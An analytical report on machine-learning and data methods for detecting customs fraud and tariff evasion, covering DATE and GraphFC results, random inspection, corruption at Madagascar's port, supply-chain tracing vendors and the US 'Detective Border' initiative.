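These results are now six years old and probably overstated the models' performance even then. For false declarations, Nigeria's system supplied the values that officers had corrected after inspection, not the ones importers had declared. The researchers tried to undo this by multiplying those values and taxes by 0.6. The results for the top 1% barely changed, although the revenue share at a 5% inspection rate fell from 84.0% to 77.7%. This check is limited because multiplying a value and its tax by the same number doesn't change the ratio between them, which is one of DATE's inputs.

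One of DATE's explanations raises the same doubt. The model flagged a used Toyota partly because the tax was very low for the car's value, and the researchers called this a convincing example of undervaluation. But a percentage duty is proportional to the declared value, so understating the price should not make the ratio of tax to value unusual. The low ratio may reflect a different kind of false declaration or a trace of the corrected records.

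### GraphFC and the shortage of inspection results

Most countries have inspection results for only a small part of their trade. When Singh and colleagues hid some of the results in one country's data, DATE and XGBoost still performed reasonably well when they had results for more than 30% of declarations, but did much worse with fewer.

The researchers' own model, GraphFC, also learns from uninspected declarations. It links declarations that share an importer or a tariff code and first learns which ones belong together. It then uses the few inspection results to learn which are false. An importer's other declarations affect the score of each new one. The researchers tested it on declarations from three unnamed countries, giving each model only 5% of the inspection results.

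| Country | Declarations inspected | Precision, DATE | Precision, GraphFC | Revenue share, DATE | Revenue share, GraphFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| A | 5% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| B | 1% | 15.2% | 40.1% | 10.5% | 17.1% |
| B | 5% | 5.7% | 20.0% | 21.0% | 30.4% |
| C | 1% | 80.3% | 86.9% | 15.8% | 17.0% |
| C | 5% | 47.2% | 53.5% | 38.0% | 44.5% |

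GraphFC did far better in country B, a little better in country C and no better in country A. The study's headline figure, an improvement in recall of up to 252%, comes from country B at a 5% inspection rate. Fraud rates also ranged from 1.2% in country A to 8.2% in country C, which explains some of the difference in results.

Country B also had many importers who did not appear in the training data. For their declarations, GraphFC's precision in the top 1% was 54%, compared with 7% for DATE. This matters for detecting shell companies, which often have no record to check. However, DATE did better with new importers in country A.

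### Flagging trade without confirmed frauds

Several studies from 2025 use trade records without inspection results. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, combined price outliers, unusually large trades and vague descriptions into a priority score for 100,000 records. The method picked out 1,351 price outliers and 1,288 high-priority shipments. Its precision is unknown because nobody checked which of these shipments were illegal.

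Bin Ramli's main evidence that the method works is a spike in very large trades in early 2021, which coincided with a US law limiting certain refrigerant chemicals. The method evidently detects changes in trade, but companies that lawfully stocked up before the limits took hold would produce the same spike.

A reported accuracy can also measure something other than fraud detection. *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) looks for product codes under which volumes rise while prices fall, which could mean that traders are declaring cheap scrap as new plastic. The study reports an accuracy of 93.75%, but this is for predicting which of four market groups a product code belonged to, and a clustering program had created those groups from the same kind of data. The study leaves comparing its warnings with real seizures in Malaysia for later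 work.

*Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) found that price deviation and unit value contributed more to its model's warnings than trade volume did. This finding is a reasonable argument for giving prices more weight in risk systems, though it mainly describes which trades look abnormal.

### What inspection records leave out

Real inspection results are better evidence, but they cover only the goods that officers chose to inspect. Suppose two groups of importers each file 10,000 declarations, of which 2% are false. Officers distrust the first group, so they inspect 1,000 of its declarations and only 100 of the second group's. They find 20 frauds in the first group and two in the second. A model that treats every uninspected declaration as honest would estimate the first group's fraud rate at ten times the second's. If officers then followed the model,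 they would inspect the first group even more, and the next year's records would appear to support the mistaken estimate.

In this example, counting only inspected declarations would give the correct rate of 2% for both groups if officers chose at random within each group, but in practice they follow tips and hunches. The GraphFC test does not have this problem because the researchers picked the 5% of results at random, so a model trained on a real authority's records could do worse than the results in the table.

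An inspection that finds nothing doesn't prove the declaration was true, because inspectors can rarely tell the price or origin from the goods. In Madagascar's customs records, 67.2% of detected frauds involved understated values, 27.4% understated quantities, 4.9% misclassification and only 0.5% a false origin (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, *Corruption in Customs*, 2021). These shares partly reflect what importers there actually do, but a model trained on such records would have almost no examples of origin laundering. To detect it, authorities need outside evidence such as the supply-chain data covered in the next section.

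The records also mix fraud with error. For customs purposes, a false declaration is one that an officer corrected, whether or not the importer knew it was wrong. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect the goods but not evidence of intent.

### Why officers should inspect some goods at random

Patterns of fraud and of honest trade both change, a problem that machine-learning researchers call concept drift. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai et al., 2020) describes a country where the main source of goods in one group of tariff codes shifted from two countries to a third between 2015 and 2019. A model trained on the earlier pattern could easily misclassify later declarations. Such drift is likely to be frequent in the United States, because each tariff change can make a different false declaration profitable.

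If officers inspect only the highest-scoring declarations, an approach researchers call pure exploitation, they never see the frauds that the model has not learned to recognize. The alternative is to use part of the inspection budget for exploration, which means checking goods to learn from them.

Kim, Mai and colleagues simulated several years of inspections in three African countries that had inspected nearly all their imports. Each simulation began with a month of data. The inspection rate then fell by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10%, and each week they retrained the DATE model using only the results of inspections it had selected. They compared this with a mixed approach, in which DATE chose 90% of the inspections and the other 10% were random.

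The table shows the revenue found as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections, averaged over the last 13 weeks.

| Country | Highest scores only | 90% highest scores, 10% random | 90% highest scores, 10% from the best exploration method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% | 61.8% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% | 57.7% |

In country T, inspecting only the highest-scoring declarations failed badly, and adding a small number of random inspections prevented most of the damage. These recovered little money themselves, perhaps 1% of the total, but helped because the model learned from the results. In the other two countries, random inspections made little difference and did not reduce revenue, so they look like a low-risk precaution.

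The more elaborate exploration methods favor declarations whose scores are uncertain. One method gives each declaration an uncertainty of 1 − 1.8 × |score − 0.5|, which is highest at a score of 0.5. The value never falls below 0.1, so even a declaration scored as certainly honest has some chance of selection. The method also favors valuable goods and avoids choosing many similar ones. These methods did much better than random choice when officers used exploration alone, but added at most about one percentage point in the mixed approach.

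Random inspection has two advantages that the table doesn't show. Traders can't predict random checks by studying which shipments get stopped. The checks also provide a representative sample, which estimates of the chance of being caught have lacked. If officers made 100 random checks a week for a year and 2% of declarations were false, they would find about 104 frauds. They could then be reasonably confident that the true rate of fraud that inspections can detect was between 1.6% and 2.4%.

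*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that adjusts the amount of exploration according to how well the model is performing and how much trade has changed. In tests on declarations from four countries, each country needed a different amount. All these simulations replay old declarations, so they can't show how traders would have reacted to the inspections.

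### Nigeria, Korea and Brazil

The World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body for customs authorities, launched a research project called BACUDA in September 2019 to develop data analysis with its members. The project produced DATE and released it as free software. In March 2020, the project began a live test at two Nigerian ports, Tin Can and Onne, according to WCO (2020).

The ports handle about 41% of Nigeria's import transactions. Kim, Tsai and colleagues planned the test in three phases. They would first compare DATE's predictions with the results of ordinary inspections. Officers would then see the predictions before inspecting, to test whether this helped. Finally, Nigeria would inspect fewer shipments and compare the time saved with any revenue lost. This is a good design because the last two phases test how officers use the scores as well as whether the scores are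 accurate.

The main published lesson from the pilot is that concept drift "could be fatal to the model performance", as Kim, Mai and colleagues, some of whom had built DATE, found in live use. They give no precision or revenue figures for the ports, so they don't show whether the 92.7% from the 2017 data holds there.

South Korea added an AI risk module, IRM-pass, to its electronic clearance system. Brazil's SISAM estimates the chance of different kinds of error in a declaration and writes a report for the auditor. New Zealand set up a joint border analytics team in 2016 that draws on cargo, passenger and mail data. Kim, Tsai and colleagues describe all three but give no detection rates, and the authorities keep many of the details secret. The secrecy is understandable because the details could help evaders, but without them outsiders can't tell how well the systems work.

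Countries with few inspection results could also learn from each other. *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection* proposes a shared store of typical fraud patterns, so authorities would not have to hand over their declarations. In tests on more than eight million declarations, participating countries detected 2 to 11 times as much fraud in the best cases. The countries that gained most presumably had the weakest systems to begin with.

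### What Madagascar's inspectors did with better information

The best field evidence comes from Madagascar, where researchers measured what happened after inspectors received a risk assessment. GasyNet, a public-private partnership, scores each declaration from 1 to 9 for the customs service. For a few high-risk declarations, it also writes valuation advice, a detailed report on what the goods should cost.

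*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) estimates that valuation advice made inspectors 21.7 percentage points more likely to report fraud and raised tax collection by 5.2 percentage points. It also reports a 14-week randomized trial, begun in October 2018, in which the customs service's own risk unit wrote detailed comments on some high-risk declarations. Where there was no valuation advice, the comments raised fraud reports by 3.1 percentage points and tax collection by about one point. Only comments with specifics, such as prices or earlier transactions, made a significant difference. A score alone would probably have helped inspectors even less.

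The gains were small compared with the apparent fraud. Importers declared values 37% below GasyNet's reference values on average, so inspectors who applied those values in full would have raised the tax on a typical shipment by about 59%. Inspectors responded least to shipments with potential tax above $10,000. If their only problem had been a lack of information, they should have responded most to those shipments. Tagging declarations for later monitoring led inspectors to scan more goods, but they didn't find more fraud or collect more tax.

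### How corrupt staff defeated the score

A risk score has no effect if a bribed inspector handles the declaration. At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, the computer system was supposed to assign declarations to inspectors essentially at random, allowing for how fast each one worked. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues checked whether it did by comparing each inspector's share of all declarations with their share of each broker's declarations. An inspector who handles 6% of all declarations should also handle about 6% of any one broker's, or 12 out of 200. If the inspector handled 60 of the 200, or 30%, the excess would be 24 percentage points.

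About 10% of declarations went to pairs with an excess too large to be chance. These declarations had higher risk scores, higher tax rates and lower declared prices than others. Yet inspectors were less likely to report fraud in them and cleared them faster, by about four hours for every ten percentage points of excess.

The researchers did not observe any bribes, but the evidence fits corruption much better than coincidence. They estimate that total tax revenue at the port would have been 3% higher without the scheme. Two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses in a typical half-year. An inspector earned about $11,000 a year and oversaw the collection of about $17 million in tax, so even a small share of the evaded duty could exceed the salary.

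The usual performance measures did not reveal the corruption. The most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because the scheme gave them the most valuable shipments. A machine-learning model trained on the same records would wrongly learn from thousands of falsely clean results that the favored brokers were trustworthy.

In November 2017 the customs service handed the random assignment to GasyNet, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but they returned a few months later. The researchers found that IT staff had apparently been switching off the trigger that sent declarations to GasyNet, which kept 7.2% of declarations out of the random draw. Those declarations went disproportionately to the inspectors the same brokers had favored before.

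GasyNet discovered this by comparing its list of declarations each day with the list of those that had cleared customs. This check works without machine learning, but it requires a second organization with its own copy of the records and managers who will act on the results. Before the reform, only 6% of Madagascar's inspectors believed that the service punished unethical conduct. But customs managers removed several inspectors and suspended the head of the IT department after seeing the researchers' early findings. In a later World Bank article, Fernandes, Raballand and Chalendard conclude that large revenue gains are possible at little cost if honest officials have political backing and protection from retaliation.

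## Tracing origin and ownership across the supply chain

A risk model can learn little about origin laundering from past inspections, because inspectors rarely find it. The goods usually match their papers, and another company or another country's customs service probably holds any record that contradicts those papers. CBP is therefore buying data on where goods were before their last voyage and on who owns the companies that handled them.

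### What one declaration leaves out

Suppose a container of 2,000 Chinese blenders goes to a warehouse in Vietnam, where workers relabel them, and then to Los Angeles. Four records of the trip might look like this.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| US entry | 2,000 blenders, made in Vietnam |
| Vietnamese export declaration | 2,000 blenders leaving for the United States |
| Vietnamese import declaration | 2,000 blenders arriving from China 12 days earlier |
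| Vietnamese company register | An exporter founded last year, whose director also works for the Chinese supplier |

The first two records agree, so an officer who asked for the exporter's papers would find nothing wrong. The other two give a reason to investigate but don't prove a false origin, since the exporter might have sold the Chinese blenders in Vietnam and shipped its own to America.

Linking such records is difficult because CBP often can't tell which company made the goods. Each entry summary includes a manufacturer code, but CBP admits in *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility* (2026), a notice of possible new rules, that the code doesn't always identify the party it wants to find. The code may refer to the shipper instead of the factory. It also uses only a few letters and digits from the company's name and address. If Green River Furniture and Greenfield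 Rivets both had street number 120 in Hanoi, they would share the code VNGRERIV120HAN.

### The same product in and out

*Trade Rerouting during the US–China Trade War* (Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, 2025) measured rerouting by matching a region's imports from China with its exports to the United States in the same quarter. An enforcer can use the same method to decide where to look. If a province imports 50,000 Chinese pumps and exports 30,000 to the United States under the same eight-digit code, up to 30,000 of the exports could be Chinese. The match doesn't show which of the province's exporters to question.

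Matching by company would identify a specific firm, but the match can still be misleading. An honest pump maker, for example, might export its own expensive model while importing a cheap Chinese one to sell at home.

Altana, a New York company that maps supply chains with AI, follows goods from one facility to the next instead of comparing product codes. This should help with assembled goods, which often have a different code from their imported parts. However, a parts shipment to a factory that truly transforms the parts can look like the first half of a laundering route.

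### Time spent in the third country

Exiger, another supply-chain company, looks for goods that enter and leave a third country under the same six-digit code and at a similar value after a short stay, or "dwell time". It treats a dwell time of less than 90 days as a sign that the goods only passed through, reasoning that manufacturing takes time.

The 90-day threshold seems to favor the accuser, though the White House calls it conservative. A factory that keeps materials for 90 days uses up its stock about four times a year, and many efficient factories do so much faster. The test therefore depends mostly on the code and the value.

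Goods can also enter and leave a country under the same code for legitimate reasons. One six-digit code covers parts for electric motors and generators, which the White House considers risky when they come from Costa Rica. A factory there could import bare steel rotors, wind them with copper wire and export them under the same code two weeks later. An analyst who has both prices should be able to tell from the increase in value that the trade is legitimate.

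A distribution warehouse in Singapore that sends Chinese goods on to America within a week could fail all three parts of the test. The shipment is legal if the importer declares the goods as Chinese and pays the duty.

### Whether the factory could have made the goods

Suppose a factory has ten molding machines, each of which can make 60 blender housings an hour. Running 16 hours a day for 25 days a month, they can make 240,000 housings. If the factory exports 400,000 blenders a month, at least 160,000 of the housings came from somewhere else.

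The goods don't necessarily come from China. The factory may use a subcontractor in the same country, which wouldn't change the country of origin, or it may have added machines since the analyst's data were collected. Exiger uses satellite images as well as data on equipment and production processes, but the images show little about what happens inside a factory.

This check is more useful for finding problems than for clearing a factory, because a factory with plenty of capacity can still ship some Chinese goods as its own. Customs officers can get much stronger evidence by visiting the factory and comparing its output with its payroll and raw material purchases.

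### Ownership links

Shell companies can dissolve and reappear under new names, so investigators look for what stays the same, such as a director, an address or a parent company. This method, called link analysis, can show that an importer with no history shares a director with one that disappeared owing duty. CBP buys data on such networks from Sayari, which calls its product "AI-powered" and announced an expanded multi-year contract in February 2026.

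A shared address can be innocent. Many unrelated small companies register at the office of the same accountant or formation agent, and one dishonest client can make all the others look connected to fraud. Companies in the same corporate group also have many links that they have no reason to hide.

Link analysis depends on accurate names, and CBP has been tightening its rules on identifying importers. In an August 2026 notice, it warned that it would void the identification number of any importer that gave incomplete or inaccurate identity information. According to Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026), a stricter rule published in November will require foreign importers, from January 5, 2027, to either pass a CBP site visit under a cargo-security program called CTPAT or use a broker that has passed one.

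To count as American, a company generally must either be at least 51% beneficially owned by US citizens or permanent residents or own significant US real property free of debt. The rule defines a beneficial owner as someone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. Brokers must check corporate charters and financial statements before filing for a client. These checks should make shell companies easier to trace, but they are meant to identify the importer, not the origin of the goods.

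### X-ray images and packaging

CBP scans containers without opening them, and a computer-vision model can compare the image with the declaration. This is most useful for detecting misclassification and false quantities. An X-ray could distinguish drums from cartons of shirts, but blenders of the same design look alike whether they were made in China or Vietnam.

Markings and packaging may give a clue to origin. If boxes of goods declared as Vietnamese look exactly like those from a Chinese factory, an officer may want to know why. But a company with factories in both countries could use one box design, and a Vietnamese factory might buy its cartons from China.

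CBP's fiscal 2026 budget included $137 million for the scanning platform that supplies images to AI models and $1 million for AI in cargo scanning, according to GovWin's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*. Most of that money is evidently for collecting and handling the images.

### Language models that compare documents

A language model can read invoices, packing lists and shipping papers in several languages and list discrepancies between them. That would help an officer who has hundreds of pages and no translator. The White House wants every bill of lading, manifest and certificate of origin to pass through an AI system, but its plan includes no error rates.

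CBP is also considering whether to require the documents that foreign exporters file with their own customs authorities. These could expose double invoicing, especially if a tax refund gives the exporter a reason to report the full price at home.

The price on an import declaration can lawfully differ from the price on the export papers. In the earlier first-sale example, the importer properly declared the factory's price of $60,000. If the exporter's papers showed the middleman's price of $100,000, a model would flag a $40,000 discrepancy. CBP asks in its notice how to reconcile such differences.

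Export papers would do less to expose the relabeled blenders, because the last exporter is Vietnamese and its papers would probably repeat the false origin. If evaders use AI assistants to make their documents consistent, consistency will become weaker evidence of honesty.

### How much of the Detective Border exists

On August 13, 2026, the White House announced the "Detective Border", a single platform that would combine most of these methods. It would check declared origins against routes, ownership and factory capacity, and compare two countries' records of the same trade. CBP officers would then act on its warnings, ideally before the goods arrived.

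The announcement mixes existing tools with plans. The White House writes that port systems "now analyze" container markings, packaging and X-ray images, but it calls the platform as a whole "emerging". *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (Curtis, 2026) reports that the administration was still developing it. In its September notice, CBP said it was "evaluating" AI tools to pinpoint transshipment risk. There has been no sign of a launch since.

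CBP's contracts give a clearer picture of what it has:

- Altana's map has been in use the longest. Its first formal contract, in 2023, was for finding goods made with forced labor and was worth nearly $10 million over three years, according to Axios' *AI startup Altana wins DHS contract* (2023). A new two-year contract for monitoring supply chains followed in October 2025, according to Axios' *CBP taps Altana's AI for trade enforcement* (2025). CBP can also use the map to work out the steel and aluminum content of a product, according to a compliance specialist quoted by S&P Global (2025).
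- Exiger won a multi-million-dollar contract that same month. In its announcement, Exiger (2025) promised to score shipments in real time, validate codes, values and origins, and list the likely components of a product. These are the vendor's descriptions, not results from CBP's use.
- Pangiam, which makes computer-vision software, won a contract in December 2023 to develop anomaly-detection algorithms with West Virginia University, according to Pangiam (2023).
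- Tru Identity, a trade-compliance company, began a two-year partnership with CBP in 2026. It is to give the agency insight into product information that importers don't normally include in an entry, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement*.

Importers don't yet have to submit foreign export papers or use tracing technology. CBP was collecting comments on both ideas until December 1.

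The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent, publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. CBP listed 83 in the 2025 edition, 49 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The inventory is only a partial guide to the Detective Border because it covers only non-sensitive uses and appeared seven months before the Detective Border was announced.

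### More discrepancies, but why?

The White House's main evidence of stronger enforcement is that the number of shipments with discrepancies found after release rose from 93,744 to 323,677 between two 526-day periods. It attributes the increase to CBP's use of its existing powers, not to the Detective Border, but tariffs also rose, which may have contributed.

The average assessment fell from about $102,000 to about $80,000 per shipment. If CBP had only caught more frauds of the same size, higher tariffs should have raised the average. The fall suggests officers were also pursuing smaller discrepancies, which fits a rise in enforcement effort. The White House doesn't give the number of shipments reviewed, so nobody can tell from these figures whether a larger share of declarations was wrong.

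The recovered sums are equally hard to interpret. CBP recovered about $35 billion in fiscal 2025 by adjusting importers' tariff bills, up from $667.6 million the year before, according to SupplyChainBrain. The White House's total is only $25.8 billion for 526 days, so the two totals must cover different things. Those 526 days also include more than a year of the IEEPA tariffs that the Supreme Court later struck down, so some of the assessed duty may never have been owed. CBP is still processing the refunds and cleared nearly 16 million more imports in just over two weeks, according to Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*.

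CBP has asked for views on requiring foreign export documents at random, partly to learn how common violations are. Random requests would reveal more about evasion than a count of discrepancies does.

### The EU's customs data hub

In May 2023 the European Commission proposed a customs data hub to replace the member states' separate computer systems. Importers would enter information about their products and supply chains in one place, and national authorities and a new EU customs authority could analyze it together. The proposal would open the hub to online purchases in 2028 and to other importers in 2032, and make it compulsory in 2038.

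The hub addresses the problem of suspect imports shifting between countries with separate customs services. The United States doesn't have this problem because it has one national service. In the undervalued clothing case, suspect imports moved to Britain after other countries tightened their checks. A shared system could have shown the shift as it happened, although officials would still have had to stop the goods.

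The most transparent importers could release goods without a customs officer's involvement. But the hub would rely heavily on information from importers, so for the relabeled blenders it might contain a complete but false account of Vietnamese production. The data CBP buys are more likely to include the trip from China, though they are harder for an importer to inspect and correct.

### Vendors on both sides

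Exiger and Altana sell tools for detecting transshipment and gave the White House estimates of its size. Altana has a further interest because it sells importers "Product Passports", which it describes as digital records of a product's supply chain that they can show to CBP. Its company identifier is also one of four that CBP accepts in a test of replacements for the manufacturer code. An importer could therefore pay Altana to help satisfy an agency that relies on Altana's data.

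Janet Labuda, a customs consultant at the shipping company Maersk, tells clients who distrust the data that using the same tools as CBP puts them "on the same sheet of music". That makes CBP's questions easier to predict. But if the data wrongly link a Vietnamese factory to a Chinese supplier, the importer and CBP will share the mistake, so their agreement won't be an independent check.

A commercial interest doesn't make a tool inaccurate, and CBP could measure its accuracy by investigating a random sample of the shipments the tool flagged and of those it didn't. There is little published evidence. In an earlier inventory, only 16% of Homeland Security's contractor-built AI uses had performance figures, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

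### Evidence the accused can't see

Since the *Royal Brush* ruling, CBP has had to let importers respond to the confidential evidence it uses against them in evasion cases, at least through their lawyers. But if a risk score only prompts an investigation and CBP then decides the case on other evidence, the importer may never learn that a mistaken ownership link led to the demand for documents.

Customs officers have long acted on confidential tips, and publishing every detail of a scoring system would help evaders. Secrecy is therefore easier to defend when officers are only choosing whom to investigate. It is much harder to defend if the score becomes a reason to withhold goods or charge duty, because the importer can't rebut a link it isn't allowed to see.

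### Flagging countries and new factories

The White House's list of risky places includes Switzerland, Kenya and the whole European Union. Zhang Ying's commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *荒谬的指控，真实的执法* (2026), objects that the category of "China-linked" goods replaces the legal test of substantial transformation with a political one. China's commerce ministry rejected the White House report on August 20 and blamed high tariffs that differ by country.

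The listed countries supply most US imports, so coming from one of them is weak evidence that a particular shipment is evading tariffs. Large ports also look suspicious in trade data because so much passes through them. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* mentions this "Rotterdam effect", yet treats well-connected hubs as points of illicit rerouting without confirmed frauds to test the claim. A score can still reasonably include country when it is combined with product, as in the White House's example of thermostats from Thailand.

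Companies that honestly moved production have the strongest complaint about being wrongly flagged. The main attraction of linked data is that combining checks can reduce these errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 shipments have a false origin, and that two checks, on product matching and factory capacity, each catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 10% of the honest shipments. Product matching alone would flag 40 falsely declared shipments and 95 honest ones, so about 30% of its flags would be right. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, 32 falsely declared shipments and about 10 honest ones would fail both, and about three quarters of those flags would be right.

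The mistakes are probably related, however. A factory that moved out of China last year may still have a Chinese owner, buy from its old suppliers and be missing from data on production capacity. If 40 of the 95 wrongly flagged shipments came from such factories and failed both checks, only about 41% of the double flags would be correct.

Ignoring these signs would be a mistake, because newly founded firms accounted for nearly all of the tariff-driven rise in rerouting that *Exports in Disguise?* found in Vietnam. CBP could instead let a factory clear itself once. Altana proposes something similar, in which customs officers validate a product and then monitor it instead of repeating the investigation at every shipment. Small factories would benefit most, if they could afford to gather the proof. Kurian (2026), in *US transhipment crackdown raises compliance burden for exporters*, observes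 that exporters must now prove a product's origin, not just declare it.

### A human decision and physical proof

A common reply to all these objections is that the software only advises and an officer decides. Homeland Security uses this argument to exempt some AI tools from stricter safeguards, which apply when a tool's output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The department's 2025 inventory lists 46 uses that would normally count as high-impact but that officials decided were not, many of them at CBP and the immigration agency ICE, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

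Human review protects an importer only if the officer has the time and evidence to disagree with the software. Just Security criticized the department for apparently treating any human review as enough in an earlier inventory. The 323,677 discrepancies come to about 615 a day, far too many to investigate each one carefully. Officers under that pressure may accept a score because checking it takes longer.

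The best evidence about a disputed origin is still at the factory. Officers can see whether the factory has the right machines and check its records to see whether it bought enough material. CBP can't visit every factory, so it needs software to choose among them. If a visit isn't possible, CBP should at least tell the importer which fact is in doubt and give it a chance to supply production records before treating the origin as false.
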